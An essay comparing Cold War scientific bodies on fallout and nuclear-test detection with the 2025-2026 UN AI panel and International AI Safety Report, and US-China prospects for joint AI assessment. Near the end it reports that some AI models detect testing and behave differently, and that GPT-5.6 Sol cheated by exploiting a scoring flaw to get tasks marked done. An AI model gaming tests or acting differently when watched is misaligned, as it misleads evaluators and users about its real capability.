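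| | UNSCEAR's 1958 report | Geneva Conference of Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Fifteen, including neutral and non-aligned states | Four Western and four from the Soviet bloc |
| Time to reach agreement | Over two years | Seven weeks |
| Question | How much harm does radiation do? | What would it take to detect secret tests? |
| Form of the answer | Ranges, with minority texts on one paragraph | A single design for a detection network |
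| Expected use | General information for governments | Technical basis for a treaty |

The Western scientists came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the others from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. With four countries on each side, neither could outvote the other, yet they agreed on 21 August. This is further evidence that UNSCEAR did not need its Western majority to reach agreement.

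American officials apparently read these technical talks as a sign of what the Soviet government wanted. The State Department lists a cable of 25 July from Geneva about Soviet interest in an agreement on detection, and another from Moscow the next day about the Soviet desire for one. On 30 July the embassy in London supported a recommendation from Geneva and Moscow that Washington prepare for the next steps in disarmament talks.

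The hardest problem was underground tests, which release little or no debris into the air. Seismometers can record the shock, but they also record earthquakes. The experts hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others, so a station that records a pull first has probably recorded an earthquake.

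The experts recommended about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships. The number was partly a compromise, since the Americans had first spoken of about 650 posts and the Soviet experts of little more than 100. They judged that the network could identify most earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton underground explosion. Between 20 and 100 a year would remain doubtful, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

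The experts had based all this on good seismic data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in September 1957. The United States carried out several more in October 1958, before the test-ban negotiations opened. The new records showed that the first movement was harder to make out at a distance than the experts had assumed, and that an explosion of a given size produced a weaker signal. It therefore resembled a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. American scientists now estimated that the number of doubtful events above five kilotons might be ten times higher or more.

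The American delegation presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959. The Soviet delegation refused to discuss them and treated them as an attempt to back out of what the experts had settled. When scientists from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met to examine underground tests that November, they could not agree on the central questions and attached separate statements to their report. President Eisenhower publicly complained that the Soviet experts were politically guided.

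### Why new evidence did more damage in Geneva

UNSCEAR's findings also came into doubt within months, when Sievert brought his new evidence to the General Assembly in December 1958. No government accused Sweden of bad faith. The report had allowed for such revisions, and changing an estimate did not oblige any government to act.

At the Geneva negotiations, raising the estimate of doubtful seismic events immediately strengthened the case for sending foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, whose leaders regarded inspection as a cover for espionage. The Soviet scientists would have weakened their government's position if they had accepted the American seismic records. An American scientist who ignored those records would have been recommending a treaty that he thought the other side could evade.

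It made matters worse that only the United States had records from the new explosions. The Soviet Union did not test a nuclear device underground until October 1961, so its scientists had no comparable measurements to check the American ones against. UNSCEAR's members, by contrast, could each measure strontium-90 in their own country's milk, so a surprising result was less likely to look like a trick. The treaty therefore does not fully explain the difference between the two cases.

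Experts could also agree on technical questions tied to a treaty. In the summer of 1959, experts from the same three nuclear powers agreed on methods for detecting explosions at high altitude and in space, a question that was part of the test-ban talks. Those methods relied largely on satellites and on instruments at the control posts, and they gave inspectors no new reasons to travel around the Soviet Union. How much a finding would harm a government's interests seems to have mattered more than whether negotiators were waiting for it.

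The two scientific bodies also differed in how much uncertainty they could leave in their findings. UNSCEAR could give a range for leukaemia and let governments decide what followed. Treaty negotiators needed specific numbers of posts and inspections, and a range would have left them to argue over the figures themselves. The experts gave them a fairly precise answer based on one small explosion, and both sides then had reasons to defend or attack that answer. In 1963 the three powers avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of their treaty.

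## 2023 to 2026: who appoints AI assessment bodies, and whether the United States and China could agree in one

Governments chose the scientists for both UNSCEAR and the Geneva Conference of Experts, but the two main international bodies that now assess artificial intelligence (AI) rely mostly on scientists who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations appoints the first body's members by name. An independent chair leads the second, with advice from people whom governments nominate. In February 2026 China supported both bodies, while the United States voted against the first body's members and declined to back the second body's report.

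### How the United Nations fills its panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. It has 40 members, who serve for three years. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and recommends 40 of them, and the Assembly appoints them. The main rules on who may serve are these:

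- no more than two members may have the same nationality or the same affiliation, such as an employer;
- employees of the United Nations may not serve;
- candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment;
- the Secretary-General has to balance geography and gender as well as expertise, and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states.

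Governments can therefore propose a scientist but cannot insist on one. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute that preceded this compromise in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that the developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and some link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while the countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. In 1955, by contrast, the United States had insisted on scientists who represented their governments.

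The panel must summarise existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. It may also issue shorter briefs. Like UNSCEAR, it has no laboratory. The resolution covers only non-military uses of AI, so the panel, unlike UNSCEAR, has to leave out weapons.

The UN General Assembly's records show that it adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States did not formally block it. More than 2,600 people then applied or were nominated. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them independently. The final list included two Americans, two Chinese, two Germans and one person from each of 34 other countries.

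### The vote of February 2026

Such appointments usually pass without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

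The American delegation gave three main reasons. It called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly conference that goes with it, a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, gave the other two reasons in remarks quoted by the Inquirer. The United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and it objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

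The first two complaints are hard to reconcile with the resolution. The panel can only summarise research, so no government cedes any authority to it, and China has the same number of members as the United States. Still, assessments can build pressure for regulation, as American diplomats feared UNSCEAR's would in 1958. The complaint about selection is stronger, because criteria such as "outstanding expertise" and geographical balance leave plenty of room for choice when there are 65 candidates for every seat.

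China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and trained people, as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a large state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. Nobody could have made this objection on UNSCEAR, where national representatives are supposed to have links with their states. Although the AI panel's members formally represent nobody, at least one was nominated by a government.

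The two Americans took their seats despite their government's vote. Washington could not recall them, although it could have recalled Shields Warren from UNSCEAR. But it is not bound by anything they sign.

### What the panel agreed by July

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report four months later, just before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. During those months it also had to work out its own procedures. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. He contrasts this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where all member states together decide how experts prepare and approve reports. In February, Britain had urged the new members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the rules.

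The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This is looser than consensus on UNSCEAR, where dissenters could have their objections printed. Readers cannot tell from the panel's wording who disagreed, or about what.

Rival governments could accept much of the content. The members put the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. They count 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. Where studies conflict, they sometimes print both results. For example, they report that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to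 others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members attribute the contrast to the two countries' different institutions, but it could also arise because the researchers studied different groups of workers.

A government would find other passages harder to sign, such as the members' statement that "the window to establish shared evidence standards and coordinate global oversight remains open". An American representative under government instructions could hardly have accepted "global oversight" five months after his delegation had told the Assembly to keep out of the subject. The two American members could accept the phrase because they represented only themselves.

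At the launch, Guterres went further than the panel was allowed to, saying "My message to governments is simple: do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This would not have reassured a government that already suspected the panel of being a step towards regulation. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was more favourable, stressing the report's independent, scientific and non-political character. This is the view of Chinese academics and does not show what Beijing thinks of individual findings. The next annual report is to inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio.

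### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the older of the two bodies. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned an assessment of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and Britain asked him to lead it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists writers and contributors from universities, think tanks and research organisations, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the secretariat.

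Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which about thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, so no government can block a sentence.

The United States and China had both nominated members for the first edition. Britain, China and the European Union were among the backers of the second, but the United States was not. Bengio confirmed this to *TIME*, which reported that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their name to the final version. They could withhold their support without a vote, and doing so drew less attention than the vote in New York nine days later.

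| | UNSCEAR | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists | Each member government | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The chair's team finds the writers, and governments nominate advisers |
| Who decides the text | The national delegations | The 40 members | The chair and the writers |
| United States in 2026 | Member | Voted against the appointments | Did not back the second edition |
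| China in 2026 | Member | Voted for the appointments | Backed the second edition |

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed on a format for talks about AI. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the American account, both sides had accepted the term, but the Chinese statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

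The next exchange was due by November. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is unclear whether Clayton will be involved in the talks.

These are talks between governments, and a joint scientific assessment would be a further step, but they help to interpret the American vote in February. Lovelace's "authoritarian regimes" presumably included China, and seven months later the United States agreed to discuss the most advanced AI with China directly. So the United States seems to object less to dealing with China than to doing so in a body whose members it does not choose. Having states nominate the members would at least partly meet that objection.

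### Proposals that draw on UNSCEAR

The idea of the UN panel came from an advisory body that Guterres set up in October 2023. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), named two precedents, the climate panel and UNSCEAR. It then recommended experts "serving in their personal capacity", the arrangement the Americans had rejected for UNSCEAR. The advisory body evidently took from UNSCEAR the idea of a standing scientific assessment under the United Nations, but not its way of recruiting experts.

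In a 2025 policy brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues call UNSCEAR a "foundational template" for later bodies. They think it has kept its authority because it only assesses evidence and leaves standards and enforcement to others. They also list drawbacks: the committee has room for only 31 states and can be slow to take up new issues. For AI, they prefer independent experts, who can "diagnose" without taking part in policymaking.

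They describe the committee a little too favorably. They credit it with stable funding from the regular UN budget, although it could not afford to hold its annual session in 2002. They also write that member states nominate "independent experts", without mentioning that these experts are national representatives. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital office, one of the three bodies that reviewed the candidates for the AI panel, so she was not a disinterested judge of how to fill it.

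In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis responded to calls by Guterres and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argued that nuclear technology and AI are too different for that model to work. Their criticism does not apply directly to UNSCEAR, because it does not inspect anything, but the differences between the technologies matter for an assessment body too.

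### Oxford's council of states

An early draft of the Assembly's resolution, from March 2025, provided for an advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20. Before the Assembly had settled on its panel, three Oxford researchers suggested that the 40 should be states, so that governments would have a separate committee and the scientists would stay independent (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*).

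In their plan, the General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open. By convention, the leading AI countries would always have a seat. A separate group of 15 to 20 experts would draft the annual report. These experts could not work for government or industry, or earn significant income from either, though former employees could serve. The Secretary-General's staff would compile the list of experts, and the council would approve it.

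The experts would try to agree on a text and include every credible position on a disputed question. The text would then go to the council, where any government could add a footnote of dissent and two thirds of members could change the wording. The council would aim to adopt the text by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough.

The footnotes resemble the ones under paragraph 54, except that scientists wrote those in 1958 and governments would write these. UNSCEAR has no equivalent of the power to amend. If all 40 states voted, 27 could rewrite a scientific finding over the experts' objections. The authors accept this in exchange for political support, and think states would give more attention to a report they had approved. They chose a two-thirds threshold so that a single government could not hold up a yearly report, as one can in the climate panel.

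Neither the United States nor China could block an amendment alone, and together they would still need 12 allies. This makes the plan good at preventing deadlock but less good at getting the two to agree. Thirty-eight states could adopt a report on time, but if it carried long footnotes from the United States and China, it would not settle much between the two countries that build nearly all the leading models.

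The Assembly chose a single body of individuals, without a council of states. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) had also urged the UN to involve member states deeply, as the climate panel does, and to leave faster work to other bodies. The International AI Safety Report now does that faster work, but nobody has built the intergovernmental body.

### What national representatives would add

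The political argument for state nomination is that governments find it harder to disown findings their own scientists have signed. In December 1958 neither James Barco nor Valerian Zorin said the committee's numbers were wrong. The United States could oppose the AI panel outright in 2026 with almost no political consequences, because it had not chosen the panel's American members.

Velasco and colleagues describe a case that supports the same conclusion. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts, writing as individuals, assessed the world's agricultural knowledge and technology. They favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming, and several large countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the result. If American and Canadian representatives had been in the drafting groups, they would probably have objected early enough to change the text, or else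 their governments would have had to explain why they rejected what their own representatives had accepted. The drawback would have been a milder report.

A scientist's signature, however, seems to bind the appointing government for a few years at most, and later governments hardly at all. American scientists have sat on UNSCEAR for seventy years, but President Trump still called the no-threshold model of radiation risk flawed in 2025.

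State nomination would also address the American complaint about opaque selection, because each government would know how its own scientist was chosen. China could probably accept the rule too, since the developing countries' bloc had asked for a larger government role in nominations and China already sends a representative to UNSCEAR.

But a government can stay away. The United States has made no public commitment to an AI assessment comparable to the commitment that made refusal awkward in 1958. In January 2026 it also left the climate panel, which had given governments more control over the text than UNSCEAR ever did. That departure is a serious objection to the idea that more control would bring the Americans back.

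A government that does take part can tell its scientists what to say, or choose scientists who already agree with it. The temptation may be greater with AI than it was with fallout. Neither Washington nor Moscow hoped to profit from fallout, whereas the American delegation said in February that AI will determine economic and strategic competition for the rest of the century. If an assessment found a leading model unsafe, its maker could lose customers and the finding could damage its country's prestige.

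### Who holds the evidence

In 1955 Brazil argued that a committee of countries could draw on each country's resources. This suited fallout because the American government owned its measurements, but an American representative on an AI committee would have to ask companies for data. According to the United Nations panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. It also says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Some laws require disclosure, but the panel thinks assurance still depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

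Independent experts face this problem too. Carnegie pointed out that a scientific report based on peer-reviewed research must leave out the newest information, which companies keep to themselves. One remedy is to include people from industry, and Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. He doubts that the panel can keep such companies from influencing it. The Oxford plan would keep industry off the main expert committee, allow up to three people with industry ties in each working group, and let companies give their views through their own advisory council.

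A government can pass a law making companies hand over test results, which a panel of individuals cannot do. If the United States and China each did so and gave the results to a joint committee, state nomination would begin to offer what Brazil promised. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) sets out a version of this, in which national governments collect and analyse most of the data and the UN collates their reports. UNSCEAR did this with fallout, and the World Health Organization does something similar with epidemics.

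There are two obstacles. The panel reports that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. A committee that depends on national reports can also miss what governments leave out, as UNSCEAR did with the Techa River.

### Why AI has nothing like a rad

UNSCEAR's members could measure dose in the same unit even when they disagreed about leukaemia. Several quantities could play this role in AI. Computing power is physical and countable, but two models trained with the same amount can differ considerably in what they can do, and nobody has a figure for harm per unit of computation. Scores on standard tests come closer to measuring capability, but the tests quickly become too easy. On one exam of 2,500 very hard questions, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models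 now get about 95 per cent right, so the test can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. A model's training data may also have included the answers.

A further difficulty is that some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Radiation measurements do not have this problem, because testing does not affect the strontium-90 in milk.

The United States and China also could not easily repeat each other's measurements of AI models. Soviet and American laboratories could both buy milk and test it for fallout. American researchers can download and test many leading Chinese models because their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published. But OpenAI keeps its models' weights secret and does not offer the models in mainland China. Chinese scientists would often have to take someone's word about American models, much as the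 Soviet seismologists did about the Nevada tests in 1959.

The speed of AI progress makes these problems worse. UNSCEAR needed 27 months from its first session to its first full report. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow at least 14-fold, and possibly more than 100-fold, in 27 months, and the committee's first figures would be out of date before its members voted on them.

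### A finding about GPT-5.6 Sol

The length of tasks is probably the nearest thing AI research has to a common unit. METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI models, collects tasks in software and similar fields and records how long skilled people take over each. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half.

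In June 2026 METR published three values of h for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours. The value depends on how one scores runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to get a task marked as done. Counting these runs as failures gives the lowest value, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The middle value presumably leaves them out.

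An invented example shows how much the scoring can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 40 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30 per cent of the time and its horizon is below 40 hours. If the four cheating runs are dropped, it succeeds in three of six and its horizon is about 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time and its horizon is above 40 hours.

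Each method is defensible. A customer who wants working software gets nothing from a cheated task, which is a reason to count it as a failure. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loophole, so the low figure may understate its ability. Leaving the runs out avoids judging them either way, but if the model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, the remaining tasks are easier and the result is too high.

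The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of four to seven months, that gap equals a year and a half to more than two and a half years of progress. METR did not regard the June figures as robust. It had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and that warning applies to two of the three figures.

A committee of American and Chinese representatives could treat these numbers as UNSCEAR's experts treated the leukaemia threshold, by stating a result for each assumption. Its finding might read:

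> On METR's June 2026 tasks, the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Current tests measure horizons above 16 hours poorly. The members do not agree on which way of counting cheating best predicts what the model can do outside tests.

Both delegations could probably sign this. An American who thinks the model is a useful but flawed tool could sign without changing that view, and so could a Chinese scientist who thinks it dangerous. The Chinese side would surely want to see the records of the runs first, because someone had to decide which runs counted as cheating. It would need METR's help to get them, and perhaps OpenAI's permission. The Americans might ask for a Chinese model to be included in the same table, so that the finding did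 not single out an American company, just as resolution 913 (X) had not singled out bombs.

The two governments could agree on only three numbers and a warning about two of them. Each could then quote the number it liked, as Barco and Zorin did with the tables of 1958.

### Adding a sentence about a pause

Suppose a member now proposes adding that developers should immediately stop training more capable models. Like the Soviet draft in 1958, this sentence makes a demand on governments and companies, and it would fail for the same reason. The American representative could say that a committee on capabilities has not studied how a pause would affect the economy or national security. The representative would also notice that the United States has five times China's share of the largest clusters, so a halt would probably set it back more. The Chinese representative might not want the sentence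 either, since a country that is behind has its own reasons to keep training.

In 1958 a Belgian draft allowed the committee to agree by turning the demand into a judgement about health. The equivalent for AI would be a statement that pausing the training of more capable models is one step that would reduce the risk. This wording would leave the decision to governments, and at first sight it looks as safe to sign as the Belgian draft.

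It is much harder to agree on, because the Belgian text rested on the members' agreement about genetic damage, and there is no such shared premise about a time horizon. A scientist can accept all three of METR's figures and believe that a longer horizon mostly means better medicine and software. The same scientist can also believe that a pause would raise the risk if only the more careful developers observed it, or if it held back models that find security flaws before criminals do. The American and Chinese delegations would probably each suspect the other of continuing to train models in secret.

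American and Chinese delegations might agree on a purely factual sentence. The UN panel has already written that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves, and that nobody outside the companies verifies these thresholds. Both delegations could repeat this without saying whether anyone should do more. However, India's 1958 draft was similarly factual and still failed on a tied vote.
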